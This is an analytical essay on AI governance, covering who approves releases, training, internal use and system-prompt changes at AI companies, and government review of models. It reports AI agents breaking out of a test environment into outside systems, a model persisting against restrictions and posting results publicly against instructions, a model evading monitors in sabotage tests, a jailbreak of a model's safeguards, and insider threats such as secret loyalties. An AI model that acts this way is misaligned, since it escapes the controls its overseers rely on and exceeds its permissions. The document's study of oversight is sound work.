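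The trustees can elect directors, but they would have to rely on those directors to stop a release. If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model that Thursday, they could call the directors they had elected, but those directors could disagree. Any who agreed would still have to call a board meeting, win a majority and instruct the chief executive to stop. The Trust probably has more influence over several years, because a chief executive who knows that the trustees elect directors has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

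In April 2026 Anthropic expanded the Trust's role. The Trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report, and it receives regular briefings. It must also approve the company's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pick somebody friendly. But outside the special case in the table, the Trust cannot block a release, and a critical review does not oblige the executives to withdraw their approval.

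Critics doubt whether the Trust could survive a serious dispute with investors. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. He complained that Anthropic had not published enough for outsiders to judge how hard this would be. Anthropic also chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors.

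Anthropic answers that the Trust is an experiment and needs a way out if it goes wrong. Shareholders cannot vote out a trustee who turns out to be erratic or incompetent. The company also says that the required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power, and that trustees with no shares have no financial reason to favour a launch. This reasonably defends having some escape clause. But the most important dispute here would be between trustees who want to slow down and investors who want to sell the product, and the investors control the clause.

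Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust and left in 2024 to work for the US government. At OpenAI he has a vote on a committee that can halt a release, which Anthropic's trustees normally cannot do.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

A committee can block a release only if someone brings the release to it. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before the public could use them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it.

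Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described the episode at the Musk trial, according to AIChief, a website about AI tools. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she was concerned that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported. Microsoft denied the story when The New York Times first reported it in 2024, then confirmed that the test had gone ahead without prior review and said that the board had approved it later. The later approval doesn't show that the board could have prevented a harmful test, though it may show that this one was harmless.

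OpenAI's own directors were no better informed. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that the independent directors learned of the Indian test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the board the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found an approval for only one of the additions.

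These accounts come partly from people who had fallen out with Altman, so their view of his motives deserves some caution. The missed review in India is better established because Microsoft admitted it. The model was not especially dangerous at the time and the review would probably have taken little effort, which makes the lapse less reassuring. People skip a check more easily when they are sure the release will be approved.

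A technical lock on launches, like the ones on model weights, would keep executives from releasing a model without asking the committee. The servers would not offer a new model to the public until the required number of committee members had logged in and approved it. An executive could still mislead the members about the test results.

### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board once used a much larger power than a veto when it removed the company's chief executive, Altman. Four of its six directors made the decision on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They were entitled to do this, and OpenAI's investors had no vote. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

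The dispute was partly about the board's lack of information. Toner, who also voted for the removal, testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto reported from the trial that Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little about what was going on. She had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

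Altman was reinstated five days later. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, had offered to hire them all. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, which the crisis had put in doubt. Toner left the board, as did Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, who resigned after Altman's return, according to the local California news site Piedmont Exedra.

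The directors still had their legal power and could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no employees. Their formal power to dismiss the chief executive had little practical effect once the staff could leave together and the main investor was ready to hire them.

Campbell signed the letter even though she came to believe that OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety. According to an account of her testimony on the website Sarkari Forms, she signed only because she feared what would happen without Altman. Her signature did not mean she opposed caution, but it put as much pressure on the board as any other.

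If the Safety and Security Committee blocked a release, it would be asking much less of the staff than the board did when it removed Altman in 2023. The staff would keep their chief executive, and the engineers could fix the model and try again. Employees who worry about safety might even side with the committee, particularly if it explained itself better than the board, which gave the staff little more than a vague public statement. But a long halt to an important model could threaten the value of employees' shares, and then the committee might face much the same pressure as the board did. D'Angelo has some experience of that pressure. He was one of the four directors who removed Altman, stayed on the board, and became a founding member of the committee six months later.

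### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR would receive access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

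METR's staff are only partly like bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can say publicly that a model is dangerous, but it cannot order Anthropic to hold the model back, and Anthropic let METR's staff in voluntarily. A damning report before a launch could make the launch very hard to defend, but the same report two weeks after the launch would mostly help people understand what had gone wrong.

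Even so, embedded evaluators could supply evidence that does not come through management, which is what directors and trustees most obviously lack. They can see more of a company's work than a part-time director can, and they do not work for its executives. OpenAI could make good use of this by having them report directly to the Safety and Security Committee before every major launch. The committee has a veto, which the evaluators would still lack.

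## Who approves training, internal use and new permissions

A company can train a model and use it internally for months before the public learns about it. The published safety rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind require fewer approvals during this period than before a release. None clearly requires safety approval before an ordinary large training run. The rules mostly take effect once a model has reached a dangerous level of capability or seems likely to reach one.

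### Before a training run

A large training run costs so much that someone senior presumably has to approve the budget. But that approval is about money, and it comes before there is a model to test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mainly covers deployments, but parts of it apply to training. If forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm during development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint (a saved version of the partly trained model) to review. Staff also start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Both rules depend on accurate forecasts. A team that expects only a modest improvement has no obvious duty to ask anyone, even if it turns out to be badly wrong.

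At Anthropic, the two executives' approval of a Risk Report also covers development, but the policy does not require a report at the start of a training run, so a run can begin between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves "relevant" development decisions, but presumably decides which ones are relevant. Google DeepMind does not require its governance function to approve further development.

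Anthropic's promise to pause development, which it dropped in February 2026, was a firmer rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Anthropic's reason for dropping it: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This is a serious argument against pausing alone for a long time, but a much weaker one against asking a second person to approve a run before it starts, which might take a day.

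A better argument for leaving most training alone is that laboratories run a great many experiments, and most of them produce nothing more dangerous than the models the company already has. If every experiment needed a signature, people would soon sign without reading. The largest runs are different because there are few of them, and because some of the most useful questions about them can be answered without test results. These include who can reach the weights, whether the training environment is cut off from the internet, who is watching the run, and whether they can stop it at any hour. OpenAI worked through questions like these in August 2026, but only after it had stopped work that was already under way.

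### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

In AI research, for example, one sign of a Critical model is that it speeds up progress fivefold for several months. An advance that took about five months in 2024 would take about four weeks. A company that added safeguards only at release might by then have built several generations of models that nobody had properly checked.

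Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical in any of the three tracked areas until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore sets the standard for resuming development, and its chief executive or a designate has the final say, as with a release.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not finished when Astra arrived, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical model required when it already had a model that might be one.

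### The pause of August 2026

Two events led to the pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in.

A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had at least one of these abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced new restrictions the next day. Confirming that Astra was Critical took until 1 September, so a rule that waited for proof would have let the work continue under the old controls for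 more than three weeks.

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, so "pause" is a slightly misleading word for what followed. Much of the pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When or how it resumed |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Case by case, under new controls |
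| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Work with Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules | As each piece of work came to meet them; much was still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

Smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to the more secure environments.

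The company's announcements between 7 August and 1 September all say "we" and never name the person who decided any of this. Formally the decision belonged to Altman or his designate, and Altman defended it in public, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". It is unclear whether the board's Safety and Security Committee played any part. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the plan, so the government apparently did not have to agree to it.

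OpenAI slowed down at an inconvenient time. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had overtaken it in annualized revenue, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, and Astra was its strongest model for that work. OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down in these circumstances. But Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the staff had some influence over the decision even though nobody needed their approval.

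Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion that same month, saying it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to other systems during tests, after staff accidentally left the models connected to the internet. The two companies may well have faced different risks, but each judged its own case and needed no outsider's agreement to continue.

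### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

OpenAI's new procedure lets ordinary staff stop a training run. Automated monitors track a model's actions and, where possible, its reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

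The run therefore stops if the people on call are unsure whether it is safe. They may be tired and reluctant to interrupt an expensive run over something that is probably nothing, so a rule that required them to prove danger first would give them good reason to wait for more evidence.

The procedure has two weaknesses. A model that works much faster than a person can do a lot in an hour. The monitors may also miss something, leaving nobody with a reason to stop the run. When told to evade the monitors in tests, Astra could sometimes do so while carrying out certain sabotage tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company found no sign that Astra was more inclined than its predecessor to break the rules, and it did so less.

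OpenAI has said much less about who may restart a run. It resumed the largest one after new safety and security requirements were in place, so somebody must have judged that they were met. That judgement was in effect an approval to begin a large training run, a step the published rules don't cover. Requiring this approval in a permanent written rule, with two named approvers from different parts of the company, would be a fairly small change.

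OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Fortune reported experts' estimates that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone had cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small compared with the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026.

### Before the staff may use a model

OpenAI added a "blocking alignment evaluation" that Astra must pass before staff can use the model. The evaluation tests whether Astra stays within its instructions and respects security limits. Astra-based coding agents then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes them more widely available internally.

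A test like this works as a required approval, so it matters who sets the pass mark and who can waive the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the test but specifies neither. If the head of a research group could waive it before a deadline, the test would be closer to advice than to a required approval.

The restricted period probably exists partly because of an earlier mistake. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the model met a restriction, it kept trying, where earlier models had given up. In one case it posted its results publicly, although it had been told to post them only on the company's internal chat. The existing tests had not picked up this kind of behaviour, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*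 (2026) explains. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and later restored access in a limited form.

Whoever approved that first internal use may have read the test results correctly. The tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, so a second approver with the same results would probably have agreed. It helped that the company gave access to only a limited group and watched them. An approval that covers twenty people for two weeks is easier to get right than one that covers the whole company indefinitely.

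OpenAI's older rules for internal use have more gaps. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment. For a model with High capability in AI research, the rules list only security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft. That is odd, because research is what a company would use such a model for internally. ThePrint reported that OpenAI says Astra has already met its goal of automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

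OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but it does not say who approves it. By November 2026 the company was presenting research, internal deployment and external deployment as three separate stages. For the stage before release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour.

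Anthropic introduced a similar check a few months earlier. It spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, before making an early version widely available to staff, according to the model's system card. A day is enough to catch obvious problems, but OpenAI's experience suggests that some failures appear only after long use. Google DeepMind may be the clearest of the three companies about which body must agree, because its governance function judges the remaining risk before some high-risk internal uses. But its framework does not name the members of that body.

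### How a second person approves a change

Once a model is running, engineers constantly change the software around it. Multi-party authorization is most developed for these changes, largely because companies like Google needed it long before they had powerful AI. Heather Adkins, Betsy Beyer and colleagues describe Google's approach in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020).

Suppose that Priya, an engineer at Northmere, needs to copy a model's weights to a new data centre.

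1. Priya requests that particular action. She has no standing access to the weights, so she cannot simply open the folder.
2. She gives a reason, ideally by linking to an existing work order that the system can check.
3. A colleague, Tom, sees the exact request and the reason. He approves it, declines it or asks a question.
4. The system gives Priya access for perhaps two hours, and only to what she needs for the copy.
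5. It records who asked, who approved and what happened, in a log that neither of them can edit.

This protects Northmere in several ways. Tom may notice that Priya has typed the name of the wrong data centre. An outsider who steals Priya's password still needs Tom's approval. If Priya wanted to sell the weights, she would have to deceive a colleague and leave a record of it.

It works only if Tom understands what he is approving and feels able to refuse. If the request is a line of code that he can't read, he will probably trust Priya. If Priya is his manager, refusing may be awkward even when he understands the request. Adkins and colleagues discuss both problems and suggest letting an approver raise a concern with the security team afterwards. Emergencies are harder because waiting for approval can make an outage worse. Google allows an override in those cases, but restricts who can use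 it and reviews each use.

AI companies describe some of the same steps. Besides multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights, OpenAI's framework states that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review", with records and a way to return to the previous state. In its plans from October 2024, Anthropic combined multi-party authorization with mandatory code review, so that nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. It also wanted its security team to review infrastructure changes. The plans were explicitly non-binding, and neither company publishes figures on how often approvers decline a request. (Cryptographers can go further and split a key, so that no one person ever holds all of it.)

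### Grok's instructions

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company adds to every conversation. This prompt is worth protecting as well as the weights, because a few new lines can change how a model behaves for millions of people within minutes, without any training.

In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company reversed it.

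On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. The company did not name the person who made the change, but said that it violated company policies and that the person had circumvented the review process.

So by May, at least, xAI had a rule requiring review, but one person could still make the change alone. The company promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, which would make the rule harder to break. It also began to publish the instructions and said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the instructions may be just as useful as the checks, since users noticed both changes.

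Google has a stronger version of this control for much of its own software. Its data centres can block a program from running unless a second engineer has reviewed the code. A company could apply the same rule to a chatbot's instructions, which are usually short enough to review properly in a few minutes.

Review would not have prevented every problem with Grok. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and this time xAI blamed its own update, not a rogue employee. Requiring a second person's approval can stop an employee from acting alone, but it is less likely to stop a change the company wants.

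### What a user approves for an agent

Usually, only one person approves each permission given to an AI agent. In a business, an administrator typically decides which tools, accounts and networks the agent may use. The person working with the agent then approves individual actions, such as running a command or sending an email. Someone using an agent at home makes both kinds of decision.

In a 2026 post on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. The company took this as a sign of approval fatigue, where people who see a long series of harmless requests stop paying close attention.

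That is plausible, but the figure does not prove it. A programmer might receive 100 requests in a day, one of them dangerous. If she approves 93 without reading any of them, she has only a 7% chance of refusing the dangerous one. If she reads them all, she might still approve 93, but refuse the dangerous one and six that were merely unhelpful. The important measure is how many of the dangerous requests people refuse, and an overall approval rate can't show this.

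Still, it would be unwise to count on the programmer to be careful. Spending 30 seconds on each of 100 requests takes 50 minutes, and most people use an agent to save time. The programmer also wants the task finished, so she has much the same incentive as the agent to keep going.

Anthropic responded by having a separate AI model approve routine actions and block risky ones. This model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It is hard to say whether that is better than a tired person would do without a similar figure for people, but the model at least does not become less thorough after many requests.

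OpenAI also uses automated review. According to OpenAI, if its monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding agent, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. When a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops instead. Stopping the task is safer but interrupts more legitimate work. Asking the user allows the person who assigned the task to also approve the paused action.

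Approving actions one at a time can also fail because each step may look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI found this with its long-running model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. An employer could similarly have users approve a plan and its limits at the start, and again before the agent exceeds those limits. Users would see far fewer requests and might actually read them. If exceeding the limits would involve a very large payment or access to a sensitive network, the request could go to someone other than the user.

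### Joint control against insiders

So far the main worry has been that one person makes a mistake or acts without permission. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the worse possibility that a few people at the top of an AI company or a government use AI to seize power.

Nobody can take over a country alone. A general who attempts a coup needs soldiers to follow him and officials to keep the government running, and enough of them may refuse that the coup fails. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need far fewer people, and the systems might obey orders that people would refuse.

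Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Leaders, or someone else with access to the training process, could build secret loyalties into AI systems that are hard to detect and that later models might inherit. A small group could reserve for itself the most powerful capabilities, such as those in cyber attack or military strategy.

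Joint control at least partly addresses each of these. If several people must approve changes to a model's training and instructions, it is harder for one of them to insert a secret loyalty. Logs and outside audits make it more likely that someone will find one. If several independent groups have access to the strongest capabilities, none of them has a monopoly. The three authors also want companies to train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup.

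The argument is speculative, because no one has carried out a coup of this kind and it assumes AI systems that can replace much of an army or a civil service. But AI companies still depend on their staff much as governments depend on soldiers and civil servants. If Freedman is right that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause, the risk of losing them gave the company a reason to slow down. As models do more of the research, that risk will matter less and the staff will lose this informal power, so a formal approval rule would matter more than it does now.

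Companies have not consistently planned for this danger. In May 2025, a month after *AI-Enabled Coups* came out, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard it was then adopting did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. The change had a practical reason, because it is extremely hard to stop a determined expert who works at the company. But Anthropic has more recently recommended that AI developers restrict even their chief executives.

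Joint control may also offer little protection if the chief executive chooses all the approvers, because they could belong to the small group that might seize power. At least one approver should therefore answer to somebody else, such as the board or an outside body.

The usual objection to requiring several approvals is that the delay could let a rival that is weeks behind and doesn't require them catch up, or leave a company too slow to respond to an attack. The amount of delay depends on how often people have to approve something. If a training run lasts 90 days, waiting one day for a second approval lengthens the project by about 1%. But if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would take more than eight hours a day, and the agent would be nearly useless. Companies could therefore require several people to approve large runs, wide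 internal access and changes to a model's instructions, and leave most of an agent's small actions to automated checks.

Slowing down did not keep Astra off the market for long either. OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Most of the delay came from building better security, and an approver who had asked about that security before training began might have shortened the delay.

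## When governments must agree to a company's release

No American law required the government's consent before OpenAI released Astra, and the executive order on federal reviews of new models describes them as voluntary. But in June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to withhold another from the general public until officials were satisfied. China requires official clearance before most chatbots become available to the public. The European Union can restrict a model once it is on the market, while California and New York mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

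### Licences, reports and phone calls

A company that needs a licence to release a model must wait until an official grants one. If the law requires only a report, the company can release the model once it has filed the report, even if officials object. A regulator may still act on the report later.

A government may also ask for a delay that the company has no legal duty to accept. An official might ring Northmere's chief executive and ask the company to wait two more weeks before the release. Northmere can refuse, but the chief executive will probably agree if the official's department could restrict the company's exports or cancel one of its contracts.

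A licence requires the government to approve a launch, while a duty to report gives it information but no say over the launch. An informal government request by phone is harder to classify. It isn't a formal veto but may work as one, and if the company agrees, a court has little to review.

### What the executive order provides

*Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to build a classified set of tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.

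The determination needs only one person's approval, because the people consulted are advisers. The wording is unclear about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both, though both seems the most likely reading.

Designation has few consequences under the order. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. The order does not say what happens if officials are still unhappy when the 30 days end.

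Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway unless an existing law gave it the power or Congress passed a new one.

This disclaimer applies only to "this section". Section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company could not sue under the order if officials made the voluntary review compulsory in practice.

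The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. The order's threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not reach it.

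### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on Tuesday 9 June. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. That Friday, a Commerce Department letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

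The letter did not describe the security concern in detail. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

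Anthropic considered the flaws minor. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, some of them much weaker than Fable, could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic is an interested party. It says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

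The models had already been out for three days when the government used its power to reverse their release. The letter then made approval a requirement, because Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use the models again.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis. The department sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

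The law probably does not extend this far. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so letting a foreign engineer copy Fable's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user only receives answers to questions and never sees the weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law was enough.

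The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access to the model gives away some of the technology. That argument fits some users much better than others. The letter covered a dentist in Norway, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia.

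A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to settle the question.

By then Anthropic had recovered part of its access. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

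According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. A restriction on two models therefore gave officials some influence over later ones.

Anthropic formally needed the consent of one department. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and ensure "alignment across the US Government", so other agencies may have had a say. Nobody has published a list of those agencies or the standard Fable had to meet.

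### About twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked it to begin with a small group of government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

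*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave officials the names of prospective customers and received feedback on them. The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government approved each one individually. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The government cleared a broad launch in early July, less than two weeks after the limited release began.

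There is no public sign that the government used a legal power to obtain this delay. OpenAI called its participation voluntary but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the system as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. OpenAI's executives almost certainly knew that Anthropic had lost two models earlier that month after, on Sacks's account, refusing a request.

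But OpenAI probably had motives besides fear of the same treatment. It was already working with the administration on the release before the Anthropic directive. It may have thought a short delay was reasonable for a model with stronger cyber capabilities, or an easy way to earn goodwill.

Reports differ on who gave the final approval. The Next Web says it was the Commerce Department, while DW, the German broadcaster, cites an Axios report that it was the White House. Lutnick's condition, taken literally, would give every relevant agency a veto without establishing which agencies are relevant, so a company would not know how many approvals it needed.

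### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that they finished on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House showed invited companies the final document on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have since had to rely essentially on memory.

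Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, as reported in Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them.

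Officials from several parts of the government conduct the review, but it is not known whether they vote or whether one agency's objection is enough. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. Testing a model at that stage makes sense because an earlier version may behave differently from the released one. But a reviewer who first sees a model a month before launch has no say over its training and little time to get a serious fault fixed.

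Excluding open models is a larger gap, because their release is the hardest to reverse. They may be excluded partly because a voluntary American review would not reach China's strong open models anyway, a point Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That does not explain why an American company's open model should be exempt.

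The White House did not plan to publish the document. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If only a few people have seen a rule and none of them may keep a copy, officials can change it and nobody outside can prove that they did.

### The review of Astra

Astra should have been a hard test for the new review system, because OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical. US officials examined it before its release on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said there was "nothing they came back saying you need to change", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

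That is OpenAI's account of the result. The public does not know which agencies took part, how long they had, or whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model. A full 30-day review ending on the day of release would have had to start on 4 August, the day the White House showed companies the framework. The review was probably shorter, unless OpenAI gave officials access before the new process was in place.

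The Next Web concludes that nobody cleared Astra, because the order did not give officials the power to grant or withhold approval. That seems legally correct. OpenAI justified the release under its own *Preparedness Framework* and did not mention government approval in its announcement on 1 September. But the officials who had limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers could presumably have asked for another delay, and OpenAI was aware of this.

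The two outcomes are hard to reconcile. The government held back GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had found that it did not reach the Critical level. Astra did reach that level, and officials apparently asked for no changes. They may have been satisfied because OpenAI had spent August strengthening its safeguards and the released versions blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities. They may also have become less willing to intervene. If the government published its criteria, outsiders could tell these explanations apart.

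### China, Europe, California and New York

| Rule | What the company must do before a public release | Can officials stop the release beforehand? | What can officials do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review under Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it may offer access | No | Nothing under the order |
| US export controls | Obtain a licence, if the Commerce Department has demanded one | Yes, if access to a model legally counts as an export | Restrict access, on the same condition |
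| China's rules on generative AI | Complete a security assessment and register the service | Yes | Suspend the service |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and prepare documentation | No | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | No | Seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | No | Seek fines |

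China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, come closest to a general licence. They require a security assessment and registration for public services in mainland China that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The company tests its model, partly by checking its answers to a large bank of questions, and applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The national office also reviews the application.

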